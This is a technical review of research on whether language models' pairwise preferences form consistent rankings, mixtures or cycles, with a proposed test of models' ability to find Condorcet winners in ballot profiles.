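Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture model only to the win counts for each pair, pooled across all four wordings and both orders. If a model had one ranking under the comedian prompt and another under the plain prompt, pooling alone would make the answers a mixture. The components would then reflect the tester's prompts rather than a "parliament" within the model. The controls for wording and order don't settle this, because they test for violations of strong stochastic transitivity without refitting the mixture. Refitting it to the answers from one wording, with both orders and fresh labels, would settle the question.

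The number of rankings a model needs also doesn't track the size of its violations. For half-lives, OLMo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B each needed only one ranking, but under a single prompt they fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by 7.7, 4.1 and 3.1 percentage points more than chance predicts. GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed several rankings, and their excess was only about 2 points. Position bias may explain part of the excess, because each figure comes from one presentation order. Something other than a mixture of rankings caused the inconsistency in the three models that needed only one.

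The study's comparison could not have favored a stable cyclic rule, because the statistical models tested against the mixture on held-out pairs all had a single ranking. Every component of the mixture follows Bradley–Terry scores with some coin flips, so the mixture's predictions always obey the triangle inequality, however many components it has. The study's diagnostics cover weak and strong stochastic transitivity and the product rule for Bradley–Terry odds, but not the triangle inequality. If a language model's choice rates violated that inequality, the fitting procedure would still return the closest mixture, and the result would look like any other fit.

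In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a model to learn human preferences between chatbot answers, including cyclic preferences. It could serve as the missing competitor. In its simplest form, each option is a point in a plane. The log-odds that one option beats another equal the product of the two points' distances from the centre times the sine of the angle between them. Three points spaced evenly around a circle then each beat the next. If their squared distance from the centre is 2, each beats the next 85% of the time, and the three rates sum to 2.55. If all the points lie on a straight line that misses the centre, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. With more coordinates, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise rates.

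Zhang and colleagues found that their model almost always predicted cyclic preferences correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Fitting their model and the mixture to the same data and comparing them on held-out pairs would show whether the mixture's restriction makes its predictions worse. Because their model is more flexible and can also imitate a mixture, a tester would still need to check whether its fitted rates around any triple add up to more than 2.

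### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture hypothesis directly and mostly rejected it. Their options were one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They grouped the descriptions into six blocks by how wrong people had rated them and showed five models every pair within a block in both orders. This gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities, one for each pair.

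A set fits one ranking weakly if, on every pair, the model follows that ranking at least half the time, and firmly if it does so at least 90% of the time. It fits a mixture of rankings if some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles reproduces all 21 pairwise probabilities. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets met each of these three criteria.

| Model | One ranking, weakly | One ranking, firmly | Mixture |
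|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted one ranking weakly. Another 23 fitted one ranking but no mixture, and the remaining 24 fitted neither. No set had the pattern that makes the mixture hypothesis attractive, which is cyclic majorities that a mixture could explain.

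When the probabilities are extreme, though, a model can fail the mixture test because of a small inconsistency. If it picks A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time each, a mixture requires it to pick A over C at least 99.8% of the time. A model that does so 95% of the time fails, even though its choices almost always follow the ranking A, B, C. Llama 4's only firm set failed this way, with at least 90% agreement on every pair but no mixture that fits.

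The computer search counts a set as a fit if it is within a certain tolerance of a mixture, but the paper leaves that tolerance as an unfilled placeholder, "[ε]". A looser tolerance could raise the count of 13. The probabilities are public, so other researchers can recompute the count and, more usefully, report how far each set is from the nearest mixture.

### Rankings that reversed with the order

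Many of the sets that passed reflect the presentation order as much as the model's values. Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triples in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. It changed whether the set fitted a single ranking in eight combinations, and whether it fitted a mixture of rankings in five. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks.

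Some rankings almost reversed when the order of presentation changed. In the most severe block, Grok's judgments in one order ranked a man who keeps his wife from leaving home as the worst offender and an ambassador who jokes about the stupidity of Americans as the mildest, and the other order swapped the two. The rankings disagree on 20 of the 21 pairs, so Grok chose the same position both times on those 20 pairs. The second ranking is the only one that Grok followed firmly. Llama 4's two rankings in the fifth block also disagree on 20 of 21 pairs, and the judgments behind both are among the 36 sets that fit a single ranking.

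Position bias can produce both such rankings and violations, so Wasson and colleagues' separate tests of each order can't isolate cyclic judgments. Averaging the two orders within each block would have been a cleaner test, but they reported only the separate orders and an overall average.

### False order from pooling

That average over all six blocks and both orders made four of the five models look orderly. Their choices fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and all four models rated violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as mildest. The ranks of the other principles differed by at most one place between models. These rankings also agreed with earlier research on language models' values and with the rankings of most people in a human study. A researcher with only the pooled data would have concluded that models from four companies share a stable moral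 hierarchy, close to the human one.

None of Gemini's 12 separate sets fitted a mixture, yet its pooled data did. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok fitted one in fewer than half of their sets. (The paper says that the pooled rankings of these three match none of their separate sets, but GPT-5.2's is identical to its ranking in the fourth block.)

Pooling favours the mixture hypothesis because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. If the rates for each order fit a mixture, the pooled rates will too, but the pooled rates can also fit when the separate rates don't. Suppose that in one order a model picks A over B and B over C every time and C over A 30% of the time, a sum of 2.3. In the other order, position reverses the rates to 0%, 0% and 70%, a sum of 0.7. Neither set fits a mixture, which needs a sum between 1 and 2, but their average is 50% on every pair, which fits.

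Pooling can make judgments look either more or less like a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two sets of judgments each fit a ranking but their averages form a cycle. In one set, the rates at which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C are 90%, 60% and 90%, which fit the ranking A, B, C. In the other, they are 20%, 90% and 0%, which fit B, C, A. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Something similar seems to have happened with Llama 4. Its separate sets contained at most five cyclic triples each, but its pooled data contained 11 out of 35, a higher share than coin flips would produce.

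### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chawla and colleagues conclude that models' preferences are mixtures of rankings, while Wasson and colleagues find little evidence of mixtures. Part of the conflict arises because the papers use "random utility" differently. Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" for a judge with one fixed score per option and noise in its answers, and they reject it. Wasson and colleagues use "general random utility model" for a judge whose scores themselves vary from answer to answer, which is a mixture of rankings. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues fit is a general random utility model in this sense, so they favour the hypothesis that Wasson and colleagues mostly reject, even though both papers reject "random utility".

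Chawla and colleagues test whether several rankings predict better than one, while Wasson and colleagues, using different data, test whether any set of rankings reproduces the probabilities almost exactly. A mixture of rankings can predict better than a single ranking and still fail the second test. With 50 items, which form 19,600 triples, it would almost certainly fail.

The two verdicts also differ because of the data. Pooling answers from eight prompts tends to produce moderate rates, which a mixture fits easily. Rates read from first-token probabilities for a single prompt and order are often near 0% or 100%, where a small deviation is enough for a mixture to fail. Chawla and colleagues also left reasoning on for the reasoning models they tested, whereas the moral judgments came from five larger or commercial models with reasoning off.

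Song and colleagues' data on choices between gambles support this reading. Like the moral study, they used first-token probabilities and an exact test, but they first averaged over the two presentation orders. Each model chose among five gambles in 30 sets (five lists of gambles, each in six formats). At temperature 1, the average model failed weak stochastic transitivity in about eight sets but failed the mixture test in only about three. So, on average, a mixture fitted at least four or five sets per model in which the majorities were intransitive, which never happened with the moral choices.

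This is weak support for the mixture hypothesis, because most of the averaged rates were so close to 50% that they could not fail the test. Only two of the 20 models, both with 70 billion parameters, ever preferred one gamble at least 75% of the time on every pair. Whether chat training makes a model less consistent depends on the criterion. Models without chat training fitted a mixture more often than chat-trained ones (28.5 sets out of 30 against 24.9) but satisfied weak stochastic transitivity less often (19.9 against 24.4). *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom*, an earlier test of ten Llama models, had found violations only in the chat versions.

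A mixture could also be detected within a conversation if a model settled on one ranking and kept to it. Song and colleagues gave 12 models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new one. The number of sets that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The order of the questions also had a large effect. Llama 2 13B's choices fitted a mixture in all 30 sets under one order and in none under another. These results don't refute Chawla and colleagues' model, which draws a new ranking for every answer, but they show that these models didn't use their earlier choices to stay consistent.

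### Looking for a cyclic rule

Two results are worth pursuing, though none of these studies establishes that a language model follows a stable cyclic rule. The first is a cycle in the second block of the moral judgments. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both judged interrupting a mayor's speech worse than telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, the insult worse than a former general's announcement that he would never buy an American product, and the announcement worse than the interruption. Both models produced this cycle in both presentation orders, and in each of the four sets of judgments it was the only cycle among 35 triples.

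Four matching cycles are unlikely to be a coincidence, and a cycle caused by position alone should have reversed when the order was reversed. A mixture of rankings could still explain this triple. No mixture fits the sets as a whole, but that could be because of other triples. Adding up the three published probabilities for each set would show whether a mixture can explain this one, since a sum above 2 rules it out. If the sum stays above 2 after averaging the orders, the next test would be to reword the question and the descriptions, because the study used only one wording of each.

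The other result concerns the direction of the cycles among gambles. Song and colleagues counted 222 triples that cycled the way Tversky's rule predicts, with models choosing the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between distant ones. Only 108 cycled the other way. One model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222. Fourteen models produced more cycles in the predicted direction and five produced more in the other. If each model were equally likely to favour either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, but that figure treats the models as independent, and models from the same family aren't.

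The effect of prompt format is a further hint. The models satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 78% of sets when the prompt gave the chances as percentages and in 70% when it gave them as fractions. Tversky's rule would explain this if the difference between 7/24 and 8/24 is easier to overlook than the one between 29% and 33%, but so would difficulty with fractions. Only 330 of the 6,000 triples were cyclic, and most of those probably have rates that a mixture of rankings can produce, so the direction is suggestive but not conclusive.

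A sharper test would predict the cycles. A tester who suspects a majority-of-criteria rule can ask the model to judge the same pairs on each criterion separately, and then overall. If the model draws one criterion per answer, its overall rate for each pair must be a weighted average of its rates on the separate criteria, with the same weights for every pair, so it must fall within the range of those rates. Suppose two criteria favour A 80% of the time and a third favours B 80% of the time. A majority vote among the criteria would favour A about 70% of the time, while a mixture with equal weights would favour A 60% of the time.

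The tester can then write new options whose strengths form a cycle on those criteria and predict the direction of the model's preferences in each triple. A voting rule will produce the predicted direction, at rates that can exceed two thirds in all three comparisons. A mixture with equal weights can produce the same direction, but its rates can never exceed two thirds in all three.

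## Testing whether a model picks the Condorcet winner from a set of ballots

With a set of ballots, a tester can check a model's choice against a correct answer. A program can count how many voters rank each option above each other option, find the Condorcet winner, and compare it with the model's choice. When a model judges by its own preferences, there is no correct answer, so a tester can only check whether the judgments are consistent with each other.

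People already use language models to count ranked ballots. At Tennessee Tech University, someone had ChatGPT run an instant runoff on a survey in which people had ranked ten proposals. In an instant runoff, the option with the fewest first-place votes drops out each round, and its ballots move to their next choice. ChatGPT dropped three proposals at once in the first round, one with no first-place votes and two with one each. Dropping them together can change the result, because if they had dropped out one at a time, a ballot transferred from one might have given another a second first-place vote, tying it with four proposals that stayed in.

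No published study seems to have given a language model ranked ballots with a known Condorcet winner and checked whether it picks the winner, so the test described here is a proposal. Existing studies cover parts of it, mostly with ratings instead of rankings.

### Building the profiles

The tester first needs a program that counts every head-to-head majority in a ballot profile and finds the winner under plurality, instant runoff and the Borda score. The program then generates profiles of three types.

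- Agreement profiles have a Condorcet winner that the other rules also pick. They show whether the model can read ballots at all.
- Conflict profiles have a Condorcet winner that at least one of the other rules passes over. They show which rule the model's choices match.
- Cyclic profiles have a majority cycle and no Condorcet winner. They show whether the model reports a winner that doesn't exist.

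Random ballots alone produce few profiles that lack a Condorcet winner and few in which the Condorcet and Borda winners differ. If five voters rank the options at random, only about 7% of profiles with three options lack a Condorcet winner, and about 20% of those with five do. With three options and many random voters, the Borda winner matches the Condorcet winner, when there is one, about 90% of the time, so a model that always followed Borda would also pick the Condorcet winner in about 90% of those cases.

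Real elections are even less useful for this test. *BallotRank* covers 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and singles out just two in which instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner. In one, the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll lost even though he would have beaten every rival head-to-head.

The program should keep drawing profiles until it has enough of each type. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark this way. It draws random profiles with five voters and three to five options, computes the winner under five rules, and fills a quota for each rule and number of options. One of these, the Copeland rule, picks the option with the most head-to-head wins, so it picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. But the model in this benchmark is one of the voters. It sees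 the other four ballots and casts its own, and the benchmark tests whether it misreports its preferences to get a better result. The paper gives scores for simple baselines but not for any language model.

Two of its design choices are worth copying. The prompt for each profile states a fixed order for breaking ties, so each rule has exactly one right answer. A fixed script parses the model's replies and counts unreadable ones separately.

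### Two worked profiles

Nine voters rank three options as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C beats A by 5 to 4 and B by 6 to 3, so C is the Condorcet winner. Plurality picks A, which has four first places but loses to both other options head-to-head. Instant runoff drops C, which has only two first places. Those two ballots move to B, and B beats A by 5 to 4. The Borda scores are 11 for C and 8 each for A and B.

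A model that answers A or B did not pick the Condorcet winner, and its answer suggests which rule it may be following. If it answers C, it may be following either majority rule or Borda.

The other profile is the red, green and blue example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with letters in place of colours: three voters rank X, Y, Z and two rank Y, Z, X. X is the Condorcet winner, but Y has the highest Borda score (7, against 6 for X and 2 for Z) because nobody ranks it last, while two voters rank X last. X also wins under plurality and instant runoff because a majority of voters rank it first.

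A model's choices fit majority rule and none of the other three rules only if it answers C on the nine ballots and X on the five. With more options, one profile can separate all four rules, as in this textbook example with 55 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 18 | P, S, T, R, Q |
| 12 | Q, T, S, R, P |
| 10 | R, Q, T, S, P |
| 9 | S, R, T, Q, P |
| 4 | T, Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | T, R, S, Q, P |

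T is ranked first on only six ballots but beats every other option head-to-head. Its narrowest win is over S, 28 to 27. The next table lists the winners for all three profiles. It also includes a rule that picks the option whose worst place on any ballot is highest, which protects the least satisfied voter.

| Rule | Nine voters | Five voters | 55 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | X | P |
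| Instant runoff | B | X | R |
| Borda score | C | Y | S |
| Best worst place | C | Y | T |
| Condorcet-consistent | C | X | T |

Every row is different, so three answers are enough to tell the five rules apart if the model follows one of them consistently. A real test needs new profiles, because models have probably seen the textbook ones and their answers in training.

### Three ways of asking

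Each profile goes into three kinds of prompt, each in a new conversation.

1. With no rule: the prompt shows the ballots and asks which option the group should choose.
2. With a rule: the prompt describes one rule and asks for its winner.
3. Pair by pair: the prompt shows the ballots and two of the options, and asks which of the two more voters prefer.

The options should have meaningless names, because a model may have opinions about real options such as restaurants or films. For every call, the tester should shuffle the names and order of the options, as in the test for framing, and also the order of the ballots.

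A prompt that includes the rule should state it in full ("the option that beats every other option when you compare them two at a time") and allow the answer "none". Without that answer, a model given a cyclic profile has to name a winner that doesn't exist. Scoring then means comparing the reply with the program's output.

For the prompt with no rule, the tester can report how often the choice matched each rule, using only profiles where the rules differ.

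For each pair, the correct answer is the option that more voters prefer. If these majority preferences form a cycle, a model whose answers fit a ranking has made at least one mistake. The wording of the question also matters, because "Which do more voters prefer?" only requires counting, while "Which should the group choose?" can be answered on other grounds.

In the five-voter profile, a model asked whether the group should choose X or Y may answer Y because two voters put X last. If the tester deletes Z from the ballots, the only information left is that three voters prefer X and two prefer Y, so majority rule, plurality and Borda all pick X. A model that picks Y when Z is on the ballots and X when it isn't must be using Z's position.

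### How small counting errors add up

Suppose a model gets each head-to-head contest right 95% of the time. With five options, the Condorcet winner must win four contests, and if errors are independent, the model gets all four right only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. With ten options and nine contests, this drops to 63%. To find the winner among five options 95% of the time, the model would need to get about 98.7% of contests right.

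Independent errors are close to the worst case. The model would find all four victories 80% of the time if no two errors fell on the same profile, and 95% of the time if the errors always fell together. At the same accuracy per pair, a model that misreads whole ballot profiles therefore finds all four victories more often than one that errs at random.

A single error can also create a cycle that isn't in the ballots. In the nine-voter profile, C beats A by one vote. If the model gets that contest wrong and the other two right, it reports A over C, C over B, and B over A. A model with 95% accuracy on each contest would report a cycle on this profile about 5% of the time. A tester who sees only the model's answers could mistake this for a cycle in the model's own preferences.

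If the errors are random, taking the majority of three answers raises accuracy per contest from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of finding all four victories from 81% to 97%.

### Telling the three causes of a miss apart

A model that misses the Condorcet winner may have miscounted, followed another rule, or picked differently from one run to the next. The three prompts, together with reruns, distinguish these causes.

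| Cause | Answer when the prompt describes majority rule | Head-to-head counts | Ten reruns with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | Often wrong | Often wrong, mostly in close contests | May vary |
| Following another rule | Right | Right | The same option, which that rule picks |
| Inconsistency between runs | Right | Right | Different options on the same profile |

Causes can also combine, so a model's answer on one profile is weak evidence of the rule it follows. For example, a model might follow Borda but add up the scores wrongly, and its answer could then match majority rule by accident.

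Increasing the number of ballots is a useful further check. With 40, 30 and 20 voters in place of 4, 3 and 2, every rule in the table of winners still gives the same winner, but counting is harder if the prompt lists the 90 ballots one by one. A model that answers A on both sets is probably counting first places, while one that answers C on nine ballots and something else on 90 has probably lost count.

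Misses that cluster in profiles with narrow pairwise margins also suggest miscounting, because misreading one ballot can reverse a 5 to 4 contest but not an 8 to 1 contest. A model that follows plurality will miss the Condorcet winner whenever another candidate has more first-place votes, whatever the margins.

### Current models follow named rules but choose differently without one

Du's audit gives the best evidence on current models, though it uses two people's ratings instead of ranked ballots. The additive rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the Least Misery rule picks the option whose lower rating is highest. The two rules favour different options on the conflicting profiles. In one example, the first user rated options A to E as 0, 4, 1, 4, 2 and the second rated them 4, 2, 9, 4, 2. The additive rule picks C, with a total of 10, and Least Misery picks D, which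 both users rated 4.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus made no mistakes in 1,500 trials with a named rule, so miscounting almost certainly didn't cause their other choices. This is weaker evidence about large groups, because each profile has only ten numbers.

When the user named no rule, the models differed in which rule their choices matched. The table shows how often their choices matched the additive rule on 600 profiles with random ratings and 600 with real film ratings from MovieLens. Almost all other choices matched Least Misery. "Model decides" means the user told the model to choose a reasonable way of combining the ratings and to explain it briefly.

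| Model | Random ratings, no rule | Random ratings, model decides | Film ratings, no rule | Film ratings, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

On random ratings, GPT seemed to choose by adding up the ratings, but on film ratings its choices were split almost evenly. A fixed rule therefore can't explain its choices, and a tester who used only one source of profiles would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Qwen's choices hardly depended on the ratings but changed by more than 20 points when the user left the decision to it.

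Du also sent 250 of the prompts twice, unchanged. The chosen option differed between the two runs in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. Claude would produce this rate if it picked the same option 88% of the time on every profile, or if it flipped a coin on 41% of the profiles and never changed its answer on the rest. Running each profile ten times would distinguish these two cases.

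Presenting the same numbers as a restaurant choice changed the outcome in 15.2% of cases for GPT and 17.6% for Qwen, more often than a plain rerun did. Claude's outcome changed in about 20% of cases either way. The ballot test should therefore use one neutral setting or measure how much the setting matters.

The three models almost never picked an option on the conflicting profiles when the user said that the model should not decide how to trade off the two people's preferences. They explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. Even without that instruction, GPT gave no single pick in 6.7% of cases. In the ballot test, the prompt with no rule should therefore ask for exactly one option, and replies without one should be counted separately, because treating them as misses would count caution as error.

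### Why two-person ratings can't test the Condorcet criterion

None of Du's conflicting profiles has a Condorcet winner, so no model could miss one. Du kept exactly the profiles on which the additive rule and Least Misery pick different options. With two voters, an option beats another head-to-head only if one voter rates it higher and the other doesn't rate it lower. A Condorcet winner would do this against every rival, so it would have the highest total and no rival could have a higher minimum. The two rules could not then pick different options.

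In the example, D beats A, B and E but ties with C, because one user prefers C and the other prefers D. That tie alone leaves the profile without a Condorcet winner.

Du's control profiles, where both users have the same favourite, do have a Condorcet winner. But every sensible rule picks that option, so these profiles can't show which rule a model follows. A test of majority rule needs at least three voters. Du's two-user results are still informative about whether models can apply a rule, whether they settle on one unprompted, and whether they repeat their choices.

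### Miscounting in larger groups

Older and smaller models miscount. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) asked four downloadable models to pick the winner under a rule described in the prompt. They generated 1,000 random groups of two, four or eight people who had rated between 5 and 50 items. The rules were the additive rule, Least Misery, Most Pleasure (the item with the highest single rating) and approval voting (the item with the most ratings above a threshold).

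Overall accuracy was 56% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, 73% for Mistral 7B and 83% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Phi-4 was almost perfect up to 80 ratings, and all four models got worse from 100 ratings on. The scoring was lenient, since a reply counted as correct if it included any one of the tied winners. This helped Mistral, which listed 3.8 items on average when the rules produced 2.9.

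Across the models, accuracy was 82% for the Most Pleasure rule, which only requires finding a large number, and 58% for the Least Misery rule, which requires finding each item's minimum and then the largest of those minimums. A head-to-head count takes more steps than either. With nine voters and five options, the ballots contain 45 places to read, but a full count takes 90 comparisons because each of the ten contests requires checking all nine ballots.

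Waterschoot and colleagues then tried to improve Phi-4's accuracy on groups with 50 items, which was 57%. Asking for an explanation raised it to 59%, and replacing the anonymous items with film titles lowered it to 53%. Including three worked examples in the prompt raised it to 85%. Testers should therefore try a prompt with a few worked examples before concluding that a model can't apply majority rule.

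The layout of the ratings also made a large difference. The table gives Phi-4's accuracy for the same groups, with the ratings listed item by item or person by person.

| Number of ratings | Listed by item | Listed by person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% |

Ballots are normally listed person by person, which is the layout that did worse. But this result may not carry over to majority counts, because a head-to-head contest compares two options within each ballot, whereas adding up an item's ratings is easier when they are side by side. The ballot test should include both layouts.

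Evidence on ranked lists comes from matching problems. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) had models match participants with each other, or with houses, from ranked preferences. On problems of size 30, most models still did well on outcomes that a standard algorithm computes, such as a stable matching. Accuracy was much lower on three outcomes without such an algorithm, and on two of them it approached zero for every model except GPT-5.2. Shortening the preference lists did not reduce accuracy, which is encouraging for elections where people rank only some of the options. Finding a Condorcet winner requires only simple counting, so it is probably one of the easier problems, but nobody seems to have tested this.

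### Resembling a rule and claiming to follow it

In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile gave four models the ratings from 1,500 random groups, each with four people and 25, 50 or 75 items. They asked for a top ten with an explanation but did not say which rule to use. They then scored how closely each list resembled the top ten under each of the four rules, where 1 means identical.

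For 25 items, Llama 3.1's lists scored 0.92 against the additive rule, 0.88 against Most Pleasure, 0.86 against approval voting and 0.82 against Least Misery. A random list scored about 0.67. The four scores are close because the rules' own lists overlap, so the scores are weak evidence that Llama was adding up ratings. Conflict profiles, where no choice can match every rule, avoid this problem.

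The models' explanations were even less reliable. Gemma 3 mentioned averaging in 74% to 84% of its explanations, but its lists for 25 and 50 items were closer to Most Pleasure than to the additive rule. For 75 items, Llama mentioned similarity between users or items in 75% of its explanations. A tester should therefore infer the rule from a model's picks, not from its explanations.

Random profiles can mislead even when the right answers are known. In *And the winner is ... Chevalier de Borda*, Burka, Puppe and colleagues trained small neural networks (not language models) on random profiles labelled with their Condorcet winners. They compared the networks' choices on new profiles with those of several voting rules. With seven voters and three options, the choices matched the Copeland rule 98.4% of the time and Borda 98.2%, a negligible difference. With five options, they matched Borda 97.2%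 of the time and Copeland 88.7%. Borda was the closest rule in eight of the nine combinations of voters and options, even though every training label was a Condorcet winner.

Results from networks this small provide little evidence about how a language model reads ballots. But they show that a chooser can pick Condorcet winners very accurately and still behave more like the Borda rule, and that tests with only three options may not reveal this.

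### Letting the model choose the rule

A model could also choose a rule and leave the counting to a program. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, built such a system for groups of five people choosing a restaurant. A program computes the recommendation under each of six rules. OLMo 3 7B, which they trained further on people's ratings of earlier recommendations, then scores each recommendation five times for fairness, satisfaction and consensus. The group gets the one with the best average score.

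Over 16 groups, the system picked the additive rule six times, a turn-taking rule four times, Least Misery and Most Pleasure twice each, and approval voting and a majority rule once each. The majority rule uses each restaurant's ratings separately rather than comparing restaurants head to head. None of the available rules is Condorcet-consistent, so the system could miss a Condorcet winner with any of them.

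In a study with 284 people, the system's recommendations had the highest average fairness rating, 0.82 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.61 for taking turns and 0.51 for the additive rule. The overall difference between the rules was not statistically significant. The type of group affected fairness much more than the rule did. The system's clearest gains were in groups split into two camps, where it scored higher than the additive rule and approval voting on fairness and consensus.

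The tester can improve the ballot test by also showing the model each rule's winner and asking which one the group should accept. This rules out miscounting, so if the model still passes over the Condorcet winner, the cause must be a preference for another outcome or inconsistency between runs.

### What models know about voting rules

A prompt that says "choose the Condorcet winner" also tests whether the model knows the term. *Social Choice Quiz Results* (Peters, 2026) gave 25 multiple-choice questions about voting and fair division to ten models, one of which was tested twice. Scores ranged from 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 12. All the questions were in a single prompt, so the scores also reflect how well a model avoids mixing them up.

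The models got two basic facts about Condorcet winners right in all 11 runs. They never claimed that the Borda count always picks the Condorcet winner, and they recognised that one always exists when an odd number of voters judge the options by position on a single scale. They did less well on a finer point, with only six runs correctly identifying which of five rules never elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other, like A in the nine-voter profile.

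Only two runs gave the expected answer when asked for the smallest number of voters that can leave four options without a Condorcet winner. The answer depends on how ties are treated. Two voters with different favourites are enough if the winner must beat every rival outright, but three are needed if the winner may tie with rivals. A ballot test with an even number of voters would be ambiguous in the same way, so the prompt should define what happens in a tie, or the tester should use an odd number of voters who all rank every option.

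None of these questions requires counting ballots, so a model could score high without being able to count them. A low score is a reason to describe the rule in the prompt instead of naming it.

### Running the missing experiment

A reasonable first version would have 250 conflict profiles, 100 agreement profiles and 100 cyclic profiles, each with nine voters and five options. Running each profile ten times without naming a voting rule would take 4,500 calls. Running each profile once with each of four rules described (majority rule, plurality, instant runoff and Borda) would take 1,800, and asking about all ten pairs in both orders would take 9,000, for a total of 15,300. With 250 conflict profiles, the share of choices that match a given rule would be accurate to within about six percentage points.

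The tester should also decide whether the model may run code. A model that can write and run a short counting program should rarely miscount, so a test without code would not reflect the results its users get.

Du's results suggest that current models will seldom miscount profiles of this size, and that most misses will come from following another rule or from inconsistency between runs. It is harder to predict which rule a model will follow, because the same model's choices shifted so much between random and film ratings. After the basic test, the tester can raise the number of ballots from nine to several hundred and add options until the model starts to miscount the head-to-head results.

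## Choosing an option when the judgments cycle

Someone who needs only the best option can ignore any cycle that doesn't involve it. So the first check is whether the model's judgments have a Condorcet winner, an option that the model picks more than half the time against each rival. In a table of win rates, every entry in that option's row is above 50%.

Checking for a Condorcet winner doesn't require every pair. The tester can run the options through a knockout and then compare the survivor with the options it hasn't met. Only the survivor can be a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner never loses a match. With eight options, this takes 7 matches and 4 further comparisons, or 11 pairs instead of 28. With 32 options, it takes 57 pairs instead of 496. If the survivor loses any of the further comparisons, there is no Condorcet winner, and the tester has to collect the remaining pairs.

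With one answer per pair, a judge that chooses at random produces a Condorcet winner 75% of the time for three options, 31% for five and 6% for eight. A winner is therefore evidence of a real preference only if its win rates are clearly above 50%, especially when there are few options.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The eight types of patient varied by age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). Each model judged all 28 pairs 30 times, with the order of the patients swapped in half of the comparisons. Every model had the same Condorcet winner, the young, healthy patient who rarely drank, and this patient also had the highest win rate. This was an easy case because no other patient was better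 on any attribute.

The order below the winner was less clear. Dickerson and colleagues compared the win-rate ranking with the Kemeny–Young ranking, which contradicts the fewest answers. The two differed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. Haiku's win-rate ranking put a young patient who drank heavily and didn't have cancer above an old patient who rarely drank and had cancer. Its Kemeny–Young ranking put the old patient directly above the young one, which is only possible if Haiku chose the old patient at least half the time in direct comparisons. If the choice were between these two patients, the win-rate ranking would pick the one Haiku didn't favour.

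A high temperature can also make a winner meaningless. At temperature 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rates for the eight patients all lay between 46% and 53%, and a patient with cancer had the highest. Win rates this close give little reason to act on the ranking.

Other sets of comparisons have no Condorcet winner. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (2026) notes that this is often true of real comparison data, and that researchers studying learning from pairwise comparisons at first assumed a Condorcet winner but have since moved to targets that always exist.

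### Why the draw decides a knockout

A knockout always returns one option, even when the judgments cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the option that enters last wins, because the first match eliminates the only option that beats it. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses the result, and the final verdict looks as decisive as it would for a true winner.

Noise in the model's answers weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 65% and C over A 55%, and each match uses one answer. A then wins 61% of the time if it enters last, but only 32% if it plays in the first match. B and C each win 49% of the time if they enter last.

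Developers use knockouts because they require fewer comparisons than a round robin. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, had a model write eight answers to a problem and chose one by knockout. In each match, five language-model verifiers compared the two answers, each on one aspect such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, and the answer with more votes advanced. This took 7 matches, while a round robin would have taken 28.

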